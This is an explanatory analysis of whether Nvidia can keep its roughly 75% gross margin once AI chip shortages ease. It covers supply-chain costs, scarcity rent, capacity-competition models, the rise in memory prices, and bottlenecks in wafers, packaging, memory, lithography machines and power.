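# Whether inference demand can sustain Nvidia's profit margins once chip supply catches up

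## How Nvidia earns its margin

Nvidia is an American company that designs accelerators, chips that run the calculations behind artificial intelligence much faster than ordinary processors can. It started out designing graphics chips for video games, and its accelerators are still called GPUs (graphics processing units). Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the three months to October 25, 2026. The company kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of making its products, so on average it charged about four times that cost.

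Customers are paying that price during a shortage. On December 1, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If the shortage ends, the margin will depend on how much the chips are worth to buyers who can get computing elsewhere. Much of that value comes from inference, which means running trained AI models for users, because many of the buyers earn their income from it.

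### From a design file to a rack

Nvidia leaves most of the manufacturing to other companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel outlined the process in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's founder and chief executive: Nvidia sends a layout file to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, TSMC makes the chips and packages them with memory, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan builds the racks. One product made this way is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work together as one machine, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026.

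Nvidia's engineers begin by drawing up the layout, a file that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. They also write software to run on the chip, including CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Spending at this stage is mostly on salaries and computing. Nvidia (2026) reported research and development costs of $6.3 billion for the quarter to April 2026.

TSMC then prints the layout onto silicon wafers and cuts them into dies, the bare chips. Some become GPUs and others the switches that carry data between GPUs. Nvidia pays TSMC for this work and separately buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data.

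Joining the processor to the HBM stacks is a separate manufacturing step. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin connecting layer, and the whole assembly sits on a substrate that links it to the circuit board. Other firms supply substrates, testing and further packaging. In a November release, published by TechPowerUp as *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia named six of them as partners in expanding capacity, including Ibiden, Unimicron and Amkor.

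The contract manufacturer assembles the finished packages into a rack with central processors, networking gear and cooling, and earns a fee or a markup. Buyers order from Nvidia directly or through a server maker. They pay separately for the building, electricity and staff, so those costs don't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

Huang told Patel that Nvidia's job is to do "as much as necessary and as little as possible", and the company's balance sheet fits that description. Nvidia (2026) reported $10.4 billion of property and equipment at the end of January 2026, against annual sales of $215.9 billion. Its suppliers own most of the factories and equipment. In return, Nvidia had promised, as of October, to buy $390 billion worth of supply from them.

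Roughly 25 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's sales goes to the companies along this chain and to smaller costs such as shipping and warranty repairs. This includes the suppliers' own profits. When a memory maker raises its price, the increase comes out of Nvidia's 75 cents unless Nvidia raises its price too.

### What the margin measures

Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the direct cost of making the products. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia sold $96.2 billion of products that cost $24.1 billion to make, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. That left a gross profit of $72.1 billion, or a gross margin of 75.0%.

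Gross profit is calculated before research, sales and administrative expenses. In the same quarter, those expenses were $8.4 billion, leaving $63.7 billion of operating income, an operating margin of 66%. They include chip design and CUDA, so some of what looks like a huge markup on silicon pays for engineering. However, all of these expenses together were less than an eighth of gross profit.

(Net profit is a poor guide to the chip business at the moment. Nvidia holds stakes in other companies, and in the April quarter gains on such holdings added $15.9 billion to its income before tax.)

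Whether Nvidia can sustain its profits depends on whether they are measured as a percentage of sales or in dollars, since the two can move in opposite directions. Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 (Nvidia's financial years end in late January), gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1%, but gross profit rose from $97.9 billion to $153.5 billion because sales grew so fast.

Nvidia can make up for the profit lost to a price cut by selling more systems, but its gross margin still falls if costs stay the same. Suppose a system costs $25 to make and sells for $100. If Nvidia cuts the price by 20%, its gross margin drops from 75% to just under 69%, and it has to sell 36% more systems to earn the same gross profit. If it halves the price, the margin drops to 50%, and it has to sell three times as many.

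Nvidia's profit per unit of computing, unlike its margin, appears to have fallen even during the shortage. Patel said that the computing power Nvidia supplies was more than tripling each year while its revenue doubled. If that is right, revenue per unit of computing has been falling by at least a third a year, and at a steady margin, gross profit per unit has fallen just as fast. Nvidia has not tried to sustain its profit per unit. It advertised its Rubin chips with a promise to cut the cost of producing a token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes, to as little as a tenth of the previous generation's.

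Profit per GPU can rise even if the margin doesn't, because each generation of GPU does more work than the last. Nvidia estimates that one planned campus in Ohio could take about 1.5 million GPUs per generation and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That comes to between $100,000 and $133,000 per GPU, including its share of the networking and everything else in the rack. At a 75% margin, $75,000 to $100,000 of that would be gross profit. These are rough numbers for equipment that Nvidia has yet to deliver, but they suggest how much money a competitor could try to win.

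Nvidia's percentage margin is probably the best gauge of its bargaining power, because it compares price with cost at the same moment. Its profit in dollars depends heavily on how many systems the industry can build.

### The record and the forecast

Nvidia's gross margin has stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of 75% in every quarter of fiscal 2027 so far, but the company expects it to fall. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia forecast a margin of 74% for the October quarter, 71.5% for the January quarter and 72–73% for fiscal 2028, because of higher memory prices.

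The margin for the October quarter was 74.9%, well above the forecast, but Nvidia kept its August forecast of 72–73% for fiscal 2028. Management repeated that range on the November call and described the January quarter as the low point, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), which includes a translated transcript. Kress, who ran the company between Huang's resignation on November 12 and his return later that month, raised the forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to 75%. Management said it was confident in Nvidia's pricing but did not rule out adjusting prices in response to competition. At the December 1 conference, Kress reaffirmed the growth forecast and called the company's plans "completely still intact". EconoTimes reported no new margin forecast, so the August range still stands.

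| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin (GAAP / non-GAAP) | Gross profit ($ billion) | Operating margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 75.0% / 75.5% | 97.9 | 62% | Nvidia, February 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 71.1% / 71.3% | 153.5 | 60% | Nvidia, February 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | 81.6 | 74.9% / 75.0% | 61.2 | 66% | Nvidia, May 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | 96.2 | 75.0% / 75.0% | 72.1 | 66% | Nvidia, August 2026 |
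| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | 115.8 | 74.8% / 74.9% | about 87 | 67% | Nvidia, November 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027, fourth quarter (forecast) | 130, plus or minus 3% | 71–72% | about 93 | about 63% | Nvidia's release in TechPowerUp, November 2026 |
| Fiscal 2028 (forecast) | about 740 | 72–73% | about 540 | no forecast | Nvidia's call in Eastmoney, November 2026 |

The operating margins and the figures marked "about" are calculated from Nvidia's reported or forecast numbers, using the midpoint of each range. GAAP figures follow standard American accounting rules, and non-GAAP figures include Nvidia's own adjustments. At the start of fiscal 2027, Nvidia began including the cost of paying employees in shares in its non-GAAP figures, which changes the gross margin by only about 0.1 percentage points. A $4.5 billion inventory charge on the H20, a chip made for China, lowered the fiscal 2026 margin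 by about two points.

Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to 72.5% if prices held and the cost of making each system rose by 10%, or if costs held and prices dropped by 9%. On Nvidia's forecast, gross profit would still grow from roughly $313 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $540 billion the year after. Nearly all of that increase depends on suppliers delivering more parts and customers continuing to fund their purchases.

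### Who buys, and what they use the chips for

Nvidia divides its data-center customers into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. It brought in $60.1 billion in the October quarter, or 56% of data-center revenue. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industry and enterprise, a group that includes specialist GPU rental firms such as CoreWeave, as well as ordinary companies and governments.

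The two groups are less separate than they appear in the figures. Hyperscalers rent capacity from the AI clouds, so some of the second group's purchases serve the first. Nvidia also moved one company from the second group to the first in the July quarter after that company changed its business model. The figures also classify sales by who buys the hardware, and the buyer may not be the user. A cloud company can use an Nvidia system for its own products or rent it to a startup, which may care much more than the cloud company does about familiar software.

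Buyers use the systems for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs it over a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, and it brings in no revenue until someone uses the model. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The model produces each answer one token at a time, and the chip has to keep fetching parameters from memory throughout, which is one reason HBM matters so much. Each request adds to the cost of inference and can also bring in revenue.

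Solid numbers for inference's share of this computing are hard to find. Nvidia breaks down its sales by customer, not by use, and the same GPU can handle both training and inference. Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Taiwanese summary and transcript of Nvidia's November 2025 call, records an expectation that the share would keep rising but gives no percentage. A year later Kress said that agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a longer task, accounted for about 80% of tokens. That figure describes the makeup of token traffic, so it can't be used to compare inference with training. The two are also getting harder to separate. Huang told Patel that reinforcement learning is part of an area that is "exploding". In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well, so a large part of the training consists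 of generating tokens.

In an interview with Huang, Patel pointed out that five hyperscalers supply about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and have the engineers to write their own low-level software. He asked whether Nvidia can hold margins above 70% if those buyers no longer need CUDA, or whether they will simply choose the chip that offers the most computing for the money. Huang answered that Nvidia already offers the best performance in the world for the total cost of ownership, meaning everything a buyer pays to run the system over its life. He added that most of what the hyperscalers buy goes to outside customers, who want Nvidia's software and can find it in every cloud. Total cost is a strong argument because a cheaper chip still needs a building and power. Suppose an Nvidia system accounts for $60 of every $100 that a data center costs, and a rival's chip does 70% as much work in the same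 building with the same power. The rival would have to charge $30, half of Nvidia's price, to match Nvidia's total cost for the same amount of work. But Huang's evidence that Nvidia leads was weak. He noted that Google's and Amazon's chips were missing from a public inference benchmark, which does not show that they would have lost. Even with a clear lead, Nvidia can charge extra only up to the value of its advantage over the next-best chip, and neither Patel nor Huang put a number on that.

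## How a shortage divides profit among suppliers, Nvidia and buyers

Nvidia's advantage over the next-best chip limits its price only if buyers can get that chip. During a shortage many of them can't, so they pay more for whatever is available. Economists call the extra profit that goes to whoever controls a scarce input "scarcity rent", and it probably accounts for some of Nvidia's 75% margin. But Nvidia also buys scarce inputs, including memory, and in 2026 memory makers began to take a larger share of the profit.

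### Who collects the rent

Suppose that an AI system needs one processor and one set of memory chips, and that buyers will pay $100 for each system. The memory costs $10 to make and everything else costs $15. If the industry can make 150 processors but only 100 sets of memory, some processor designers will go without memory. A designer who gets memory for $10 makes $75 on each system, so a designer without any would offer more than $10. The bidding can go on until the price of memory reaches $85 and the designers earn nothing. If the industry instead has 150 sets of memory and 100 processors, the memory makers undercut each other until they get little more than $10, and the designers keep nearly all of the $75, while buyers still pay $100.

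Real supply chains are less extreme, because a few large firms bargain on each side. Each side's share of the profit depends on how well it could manage without the other. Memory makers are currently in a strong position. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the type accelerators use, and that their output still trails demand. Apple and Qualcomm have also raised prices because of chip shortages. A memory maker that fell out with Nvidia could therefore sell to other customers, while Nvidia can't build its systems without memory.

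Fortune attributes Nvidia's high prices to TSMC's inability to make enough chips, which should let TSMC raise its own prices until it collects most of the extra profit from the shortage. Yet Nvidia has blamed its recent cost increases on memory. One possible reason is that TSMC values its relationship with Nvidia more than the extra profit. Huang told Patel that the two companies have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract, and that "rough justice" evens out the good deals and the bad ones. That is only one side's description, but a firm with a scarce input does have to choose to charge for the scarcity, and if it doesn't, the extra profit goes to its customer.

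### Why limited capacity keeps prices up

In the simplest model of price competition, which goes back to Joseph Bertrand, two sellers of identical goods are enough to eliminate profit. Whoever charges a penny less gets every customer, so each keeps undercutting the other until the price equals the cost of making one more unit. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) analyzes the case where sellers must build capacity before setting prices.

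Suppose two firms sell identical chips. Each pays $20 per unit of capacity, and production after that is free. At a price of $60, buyers want 80 chips, and each $1 increase in price reduces demand by one chip. Each firm has built 40 units of capacity and charges $60. Cutting the price to $59 wouldn't increase a firm's sales, because it has no more chips to sell. If it raised the price to $65, it would sell only 35 chips, and its revenue would fall from $2,400 to $2,275. Both firms therefore keep the price at $60, three times their cost, even though their chips are identical.

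If each firm could supply the entire market, undercutting would be profitable again, and the price would fall to the cost of running the factory, which is zero here. Neither firm would recover what it had spent on capacity. Kreps and Scheinkman proved that, under their assumptions, firms that foresee this build much less capacity than that. They choose the same quantities as in an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which firms decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. In the example, each firm chooses 40 units.

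The proof covers two firms, but the Cournot calculation works for any number. In the example, the price is $50 with three sellers, for a margin of 60%, and about $31 with ten, for a margin of 35%. Margins shrink as the number of sellers grows, but sellers still make a profit even though their goods are interchangeable.

The result depends on which buyers get the lower-priced firm's chips when that firm sells out. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that the chips go to the buyers who value them most. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, found that if the chips are allocated at random instead, firms tend to build more capacity and compete harder. A queue such as Nvidia's is probably closer to random allocation.

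Memory fits the model well because three firms make similar products in factories they must plan years ahead. Nvidia fits it less well because its systems differ from its rivals' and other companies own most of the factories. Once capacity is ample, only the differences between its systems and its rivals' can hold Nvidia's price above cost. Suppose a rival's system costs $20 to make and competition has driven its price down to $20. If a buyer thinks an Nvidia system is worth $40 more, Nvidia can charge up to $60 even when chips are plentiful. If Nvidia's system also costs $20 to make, its margin at $60 is 67%, the same as the two firms with identical chips earned from limited capacity.

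So a high margin during a shortage is weak evidence about margins afterwards. Nvidia's accounts would look the same whether its profit came from a better product or from a shortage of chips from all suppliers, but only the profit from a better product would outlast the shortage.

### How cost and price move the margin

Gross margin is 1 − cost/price, so the system in the earlier example, which costs $25 to make and sells for $100, has a margin of 75%. If memory makes up 35% of the cost, or $8.75, and becomes 40% more expensive, the cost rises by $3.50 to $28.50 and the margin drops to 71.5%.

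Nvidia has to raise its price by 3.6% to get its margin back to 72.5%. Getting back to 75% takes a 14% increase, because at that margin the price is four times the cost, so each extra dollar of cost adds four dollars to the price. On an original price of $100, buyers would pay $14 more. Of that, $3.50 would cover the higher cost of memory and $10.50 would be additional profit for Nvidia.

The numbers below are illustrative and describe a single system.

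| Case | Price | Cost | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $25 | 75% | $75 |
| Memory 40% more expensive | $100 | $28.50 | 71.5% | $71.50 |
| The same, with Nvidia's price up 3.6% | $103.60 | $28.50 | 72.5% | $75.10 |
| The same, with Nvidia's price up 14% | $114 | $28.50 | 75% | $85.50 |
| Memory back to its old price, Nvidia's price still up 3.6% | $103.60 | $25 | 75.9% | $78.60 |
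| Starting point, with Nvidia's price cut by 20% | $80 | $25 | 68.75% | $55 |
| The same price cut, with memory still expensive | $80 | $28.50 | 64.4% | $51.50 |

An end to the shortages could raise or lower Nvidia's margin. If memory gets cheaper and Nvidia keeps its price, the margin rises to almost 76% in the table. If computing becomes plentiful and Nvidia has to cut its price by 20%, the margin falls moderately, but gross profit per system falls by 27%.

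Price cuts reduce Nvidia's gross margin only slightly because its costs are so small relative to its price. Starting from a 75% margin, a 1% price cut lowers the margin by only a quarter of a point but reduces the gross profit on each system by 1.3%. Cheaper memory could even offset the fall in margin completely. If Nvidia cut its price by 20% while memory costs fell by 57%, the margin would still be 75%, but gross profit would fall from $75 to $60 for every $100 of the original price.

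Memory is also unlikely to get cheaper without other changes that affect Nvidia's margin. In August 2026, Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the AI buildout was causing much of the memory shortage. If AI spending slows, memory will get cheaper, but Nvidia's customers will also lose their reason to pay so much. If new memory factories end the shortage instead, Nvidia can build more systems, but so can its rivals. Nvidia's margin would gain most if memory became plentiful while another shortage, such as a shortage of chips from TSMC, still limited the supply of accelerators.

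### The memory shock of 2026

On its November 2025 call, Nvidia said it expected its gross margin to stay in the mid-70s over the following year despite rising input costs, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The margin stayed there for three quarters. But in August 2026 Kress said that memory prices had risen further than Nvidia had expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Nvidia forecast that its margin would reach a low in the January quarter and then recover. That recovery relies on Nvidia's own price increases, which take effect early in fiscal 2028.

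Nvidia's margin dips before it recovers because Nvidia sells systems months before it delivers them. According to iNews24, a Korean news site, Nvidia can't easily raise prices on orders it has already agreed, so for now it has to absorb the higher cost of memory (*엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등*, 2026). Prices on new orders will include that cost. Nvidia has also signed multi-year memory contracts, which secure supply but don't reverse the price increase.

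In the October quarter, Nvidia's costs were $25.10 for every $100 of sales. The midpoint of its forecast for the January quarter puts them at $28.50, about 14% higher if prices and the product mix stay the same. The mix is changing, however. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the new Vera Rubin systems' first-quarter sales at about a sixth of Nvidia's total. On quarterly sales of $130 billion, the extra $3.40 of costs per $100 would reduce gross profit by roughly $4.4 billion.

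If memory accounts for all of that, its share of Nvidia's costs multiplied by its price increase must be about 14%. The table assumes a 35% share and a 40% increase, but a 20% share and a 70% increase would fit equally well. Nvidia doesn't report memory costs separately, so we can't tell from its accounts which pair is closer or how much of the increase is profit for the memory makers. Most of it should be profit if, as Fortune's account suggests, prices rose because of strong demand rather than more expensive materials.

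Although the recovery to 72–73% is modest as a percentage, it may fully restore Nvidia's gross profit per system in dollars. If Nvidia adds $3.50 to its price to cover the extra $3.50 of memory, its gross profit is still $75 on a price of $103.50. That is a margin of 72.5%, the middle of the forecast for fiscal 2028. If costs rise by more, as Kress's remark about next year suggests they will, a 72.5% margin means Nvidia makes more on each system than before the shock. At a cost of $30, for example, the price would be about $109 and gross profit about $79.

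*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the company as resetting its margin after absorbing cost increases, which is a fair description of the January quarter. For fiscal 2028, however, the arithmetic implies that Nvidia's customers absorb the increase, and that its margin percentage falls mainly because the same profit is divided by a higher price.

Customers have heard about price increases much larger than 3.6%. According to unnamed people cited by Fortune, server builders told some of Nvidia's biggest customers, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases. The increases would apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including Vera Rubin, and would depend on the chip generation and the amount of memory. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

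If Nvidia raised its own price by 15% and its margin were 72.5%, its cost per system would have to rise 26%, from $25 to about $31.60, and its gross profit per system would grow from $75 to about $83. That is possible, but the 15% is probably not Nvidia's own increase, because a server builder may also pay more for other parts, including any memory it buys itself, and may add its own markup. A 4% increase in Nvidia's price would roughly match the cost Nvidia expects for the January quarter, while an increase near 15% would mean much more expensive memory or a larger profit on each system.

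Nvidia's forecasts imply that its direct costs will grow by more than 80%, from about $110 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $200 billion in fiscal 2028, while its gross profit will grow by a little over 70%. Suppliers would therefore receive a larger share of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia would still keep about 70 cents of each additional dollar of sales as gross profit.

Nvidia can pass on the increase more easily because its rivals need memory too. If memory adds $3.50 to the cost of every comparable accelerator and every seller raises its price by $3.50, the gap between Nvidia's price and a rival's stays the same, and buyers have no new reason to switch. Similarly, according to Fortune, how much the increases help the large cloud companies' own chips will likely depend on whether those companies can secure memory.

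### Whether Nvidia charges less than it could

Nvidia doesn't sell its systems to the highest bidder, even though it has more orders than it can fill. When Patel asked Huang why in April 2026, Huang answered, "We never do that," and called it "a bad business practice". He said other chip companies raise their prices when demand is high, but Nvidia sticks to its quoted price even "if demand goes through the roof". Nvidia fills orders first in, first out, but may serve another customer first if a buyer's data center isn't ready.

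If that is right, Nvidia doesn't capture all of the scarcity rent. A cloud company that buys a system for $100 when others would have paid $120 gains $20 of value. It can collect the $20 by renting out the system at the going rate, or use the system itself and compute more cheaply than its competitors. Huang told analysts in August that renting out GPUs was "insanely profitable", and said he had heard that data centers now earn back their cost in less than a year. That evidence is second-hand and comes from the person selling the GPUs, so it doesn't establish how much buyers could pay, but it is consistent with buyers keeping some of the rent.

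Unmet demand is better evidence. In an auction, the price rises until the only buyers left are those the seller can supply. Kress said in August that Nvidia's customers were planning purchases that would have doubled its sales in fiscal 2028, while supply allowed growth of about 70%. At the prices they expected to pay, customers therefore wanted about 18% more than Nvidia could deliver.

The price increase needed to remove that excess depends on how buyers respond. If each 1% increase reduced their orders by 1%, Nvidia could charge about 18% more and still sell everything. If buyers were twice as sensitive, the figure would be under 9%, and if they were half as sensitive, about 38%. On annual sales of around $700 billion, 18% is well over $100 billion. The true amount may be a good deal smaller, since customers who expect to receive only part of an order have good reason to order more than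 they need.

Huang's rule keeps Nvidia from raising a price after quoting it, but it doesn't limit the next quote. Nvidia brings out new systems every year and can set a new price for each. It estimates its sales per gigawatt of data-center capacity at about $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The newer system does far more work, and the $40 billion covers more kinds of products, so the increase is not purely a price rise. But a new generation gives Nvidia a chance to charge for scarcity without raising a price it has already quoted. Nvidia has also started to collect a share of some cloud companies' rental revenue, which is another way to recover profit it gave up in the original sale.

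The price increases for fiscal 2028 don't strictly contradict what Huang told Patel if Nvidia applies them only to new orders. Shilov attributes the increases to rising costs rather than demand, and the forecast margin of 72–73% is about what Nvidia would get if it only passed on its costs.

The increases lend Huang's statement some support. When supply is fixed, the most that buyers will pay depends on how many systems there are and how useful they are, not on the price of memory. A company already charging that maximum would have to accept a lower profit if memory prices rose, because raising its own prices would drive away some buyers and leave it with unsold systems. Nvidia expects to raise its prices and still sell everything it can make, which suggests that it was charging less than the maximum before.

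Another possible explanation is that the maximum rose during 2026 as AI systems became more useful, and Nvidia is only following it. Nvidia's raised forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 doesn't help to decide between the two explanations, because revenue includes the price increases. When Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked on the August call how much of the expected growth came from pricing, Huang talked about customers and products but gave no figure. Kress's confirmation on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply is more informative. If customers had already heard about the increases by then, the new prices are still too low to clear the market.

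Charging less than buyers would pay would give Nvidia some protection when supply catches up. Suppose Nvidia charges $100 for a system that would fetch $120 at auction, and new supply lowers the auction price to $105. Nvidia can keep its price at $100 and sell more systems. The cloud companies bear the loss, because their discount from the auction price shrinks from $20 to $5. Nvidia would face pressure to cut its price only if the auction price fell below $100. Critics who count the entire markup buyers would accept in a shortage as Nvidia's profit therefore overestimate how much Nvidia has to lose.

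Cloud companies take the first loss when rental rates fall, which protects Nvidia's margins up to a point. That protection shrinks whenever Nvidia raises its price by more than its costs rise, and a large enough increase in supply or fall in demand would eliminate it. Lower rental rates would also leave the cloud companies, which Nvidia relies on to keep buying, with less money for their next order.

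## Which shortages limit AI chips and when they may end

An AI system needs processors, packaging, memory and a building with power, and extra supply of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose next year's wafers are enough for 130 systems, packaging for 120, finished data centers for 115 and memory for 110. Buyers can put only 110 systems to work. If memory makers then raise their output by 20%, the number of working systems rises only to 115, or by less than 5%, because data centers become the limit.

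In August 2026 Kress said that supply would remain a bottleneck for Nvidia at least through the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028, and Nvidia described its growth forecast for that year as constrained by supply. Supply remains a constraint even with the higher forecast of about 75%. On December 1 Kress said that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, EconoTimes reported.

### Advanced wafers

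TSMC makes processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. It labels its manufacturing processes in nanometers, and a lower number means more transistors in the same area. Nvidia is the largest customer for the 3-nanometer process. In the April interview, Patel quoted an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that AI would take 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

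If total output stayed the same, that shift would give AI 43% more wafers. Once AI has 86% of the wafers, taking all the rest from phones and other products would give it only another 16%. Further growth has to come from new factories, higher output from existing ones or a move to newer processes.

On an April call, TSMC (2026) said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size, but it is doing so for 3-nanometer. The start dates below come from a transcript of TSMC's October call in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). The last column assumes that the ramp begins when volume production does.

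| New 3-nanometer factory | Start of volume production | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 | First half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |
| Japan (second factory) | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |

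Some relief will come sooner. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, and it expects its annual 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. It is building nearly 20 factories around the world.

TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about three-fifths of what it spent in the previous three years combined. It announced that budget and another $100 billion for Arizona in July, on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no schedule for the Arizona money and said the timing would depend on the market. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Goldman Sachs forecasts that TSMC will invest $85 billion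 in 2027, and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

So far the spending hasn't closed the gap. In June, Wei called supply "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). But Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests while TSMC expands (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). On November 23, DIGITIMES still described TSMC's advanced capacity as short of demand (2026, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求*).

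### Packaging

CoWoS packaging was the best-known bottleneck earlier in the AI boom. In April 2026, Huang told Patel that the industry had "swarmed" it for two years, doubling capacity several times, and that it was now in "fairly good shape". Three months later, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity "is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

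Huang and Wei can both be right, because Huang was speaking for Nvidia, which reserves a great deal of capacity in advance, while Wei was speaking about all of TSMC's customers, including companies that design custom chips. Packaging may be holding back Nvidia's rivals more than Nvidia. CoWoS may also have become tight again between April and July.

Packages are also getting bigger, so each one uses more packaging capacity. TSMC now produces packages five times the reticle limit, which is the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times the limit. If packaging lines could process only a fixed total area, moving from five to nine times the limit would cut the number of packages by 44%, although each would hold more silicon.

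TSMC doesn't give its CoWoS capacity in units, but its packaging revenue suggests that capacity is growing rapidly. Advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. If the share rises from 10.5% to 13% while total sales grow by 44%, packaging revenue would rise by almost 80%. Higher prices could account for some of that increase. TSMC has set aside 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It hasn't said when packaging supply will catch up with demand. Huang estimated that adding CoWoS capacity takes two to three years, the same as adding chip capacity.

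### Memory

Memory makers also need large new factories. HBM uses more wafer area per bit than ordinary memory, and when manufacturers switch production to it, they make less memory for phones and computers, so a shortage in AI spreads to other products. TSMC lists HBM base dies, the chips at the bottom of each stack, among the products that use its 3-nanometer process, so making more HBM can take up some of the wafers that accelerators need.

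The memory shortage has hurt Nvidia's margin forecast more visibly than any other shortage. In July, TSMC's Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin, which was 86% compared with TSMC's 67.7%.

But high prices don't prove that memory is the tightest limit on the number of systems. Wei said that TSMC wouldn't suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that. A memory shortage therefore mainly raises prices, while a shortage of TSMC's wafers leads more to longer waits. When Morgan Stanley analyst Joe Moore asked on Nvidia's August call which constraint kept growth at 70% when demand would support 100%, Huang didn't single out a component. He talked mostly about demand and the difficulty of securing land, power and buildings.

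Nvidia says it is working with all three big memory makers to add capacity, but it has not said when the shortage will ease. If a memory factory takes as long to build as one of TSMC's, a project begun in 2026 would start production in 2028 or 2029, and any begun earlier would help sooner. In the meantime, AI companies can get more memory if other buyers buy less, which may already be happening. TSMC said in both July and October that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets.

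### Chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC and the big memory makers use them, so a shortage can slow growth in both processor and memory production. The machines contain mirrors and light sources that few companies can make, and ASML can't increase its output much until those suppliers expand.

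Patel asked Huang how the industry could double the number of EUV machines every year. Huang answered that it was easy to do within two or three years, given a signal of demand, and that ASML would follow once TSMC was convinced. In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan said on TSMC's call that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. That is roughly the delay Huang described, but TSMC or a memory maker still has to install the machines and ramp up production. If that takes one to two years, as Wei estimated for a factory, the additional chips will arrive in 2029 or 2030.

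In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it prepares well ahead with its equipment suppliers, but by October it was describing equipment supply as tight.

### Power and finished data centers

A data center needs land, a grid connection or its own power plant, cooling equipment and electricians. Delays to any of these can leave finished chips unused. On the August call, Huang said that sites with power often have to be secured two or three years ahead. In the interview with Patel, he was more worried about energy than about chips, saying that energy projects "take a long time", and he named plumbers and electricians as the hardest bottleneck.

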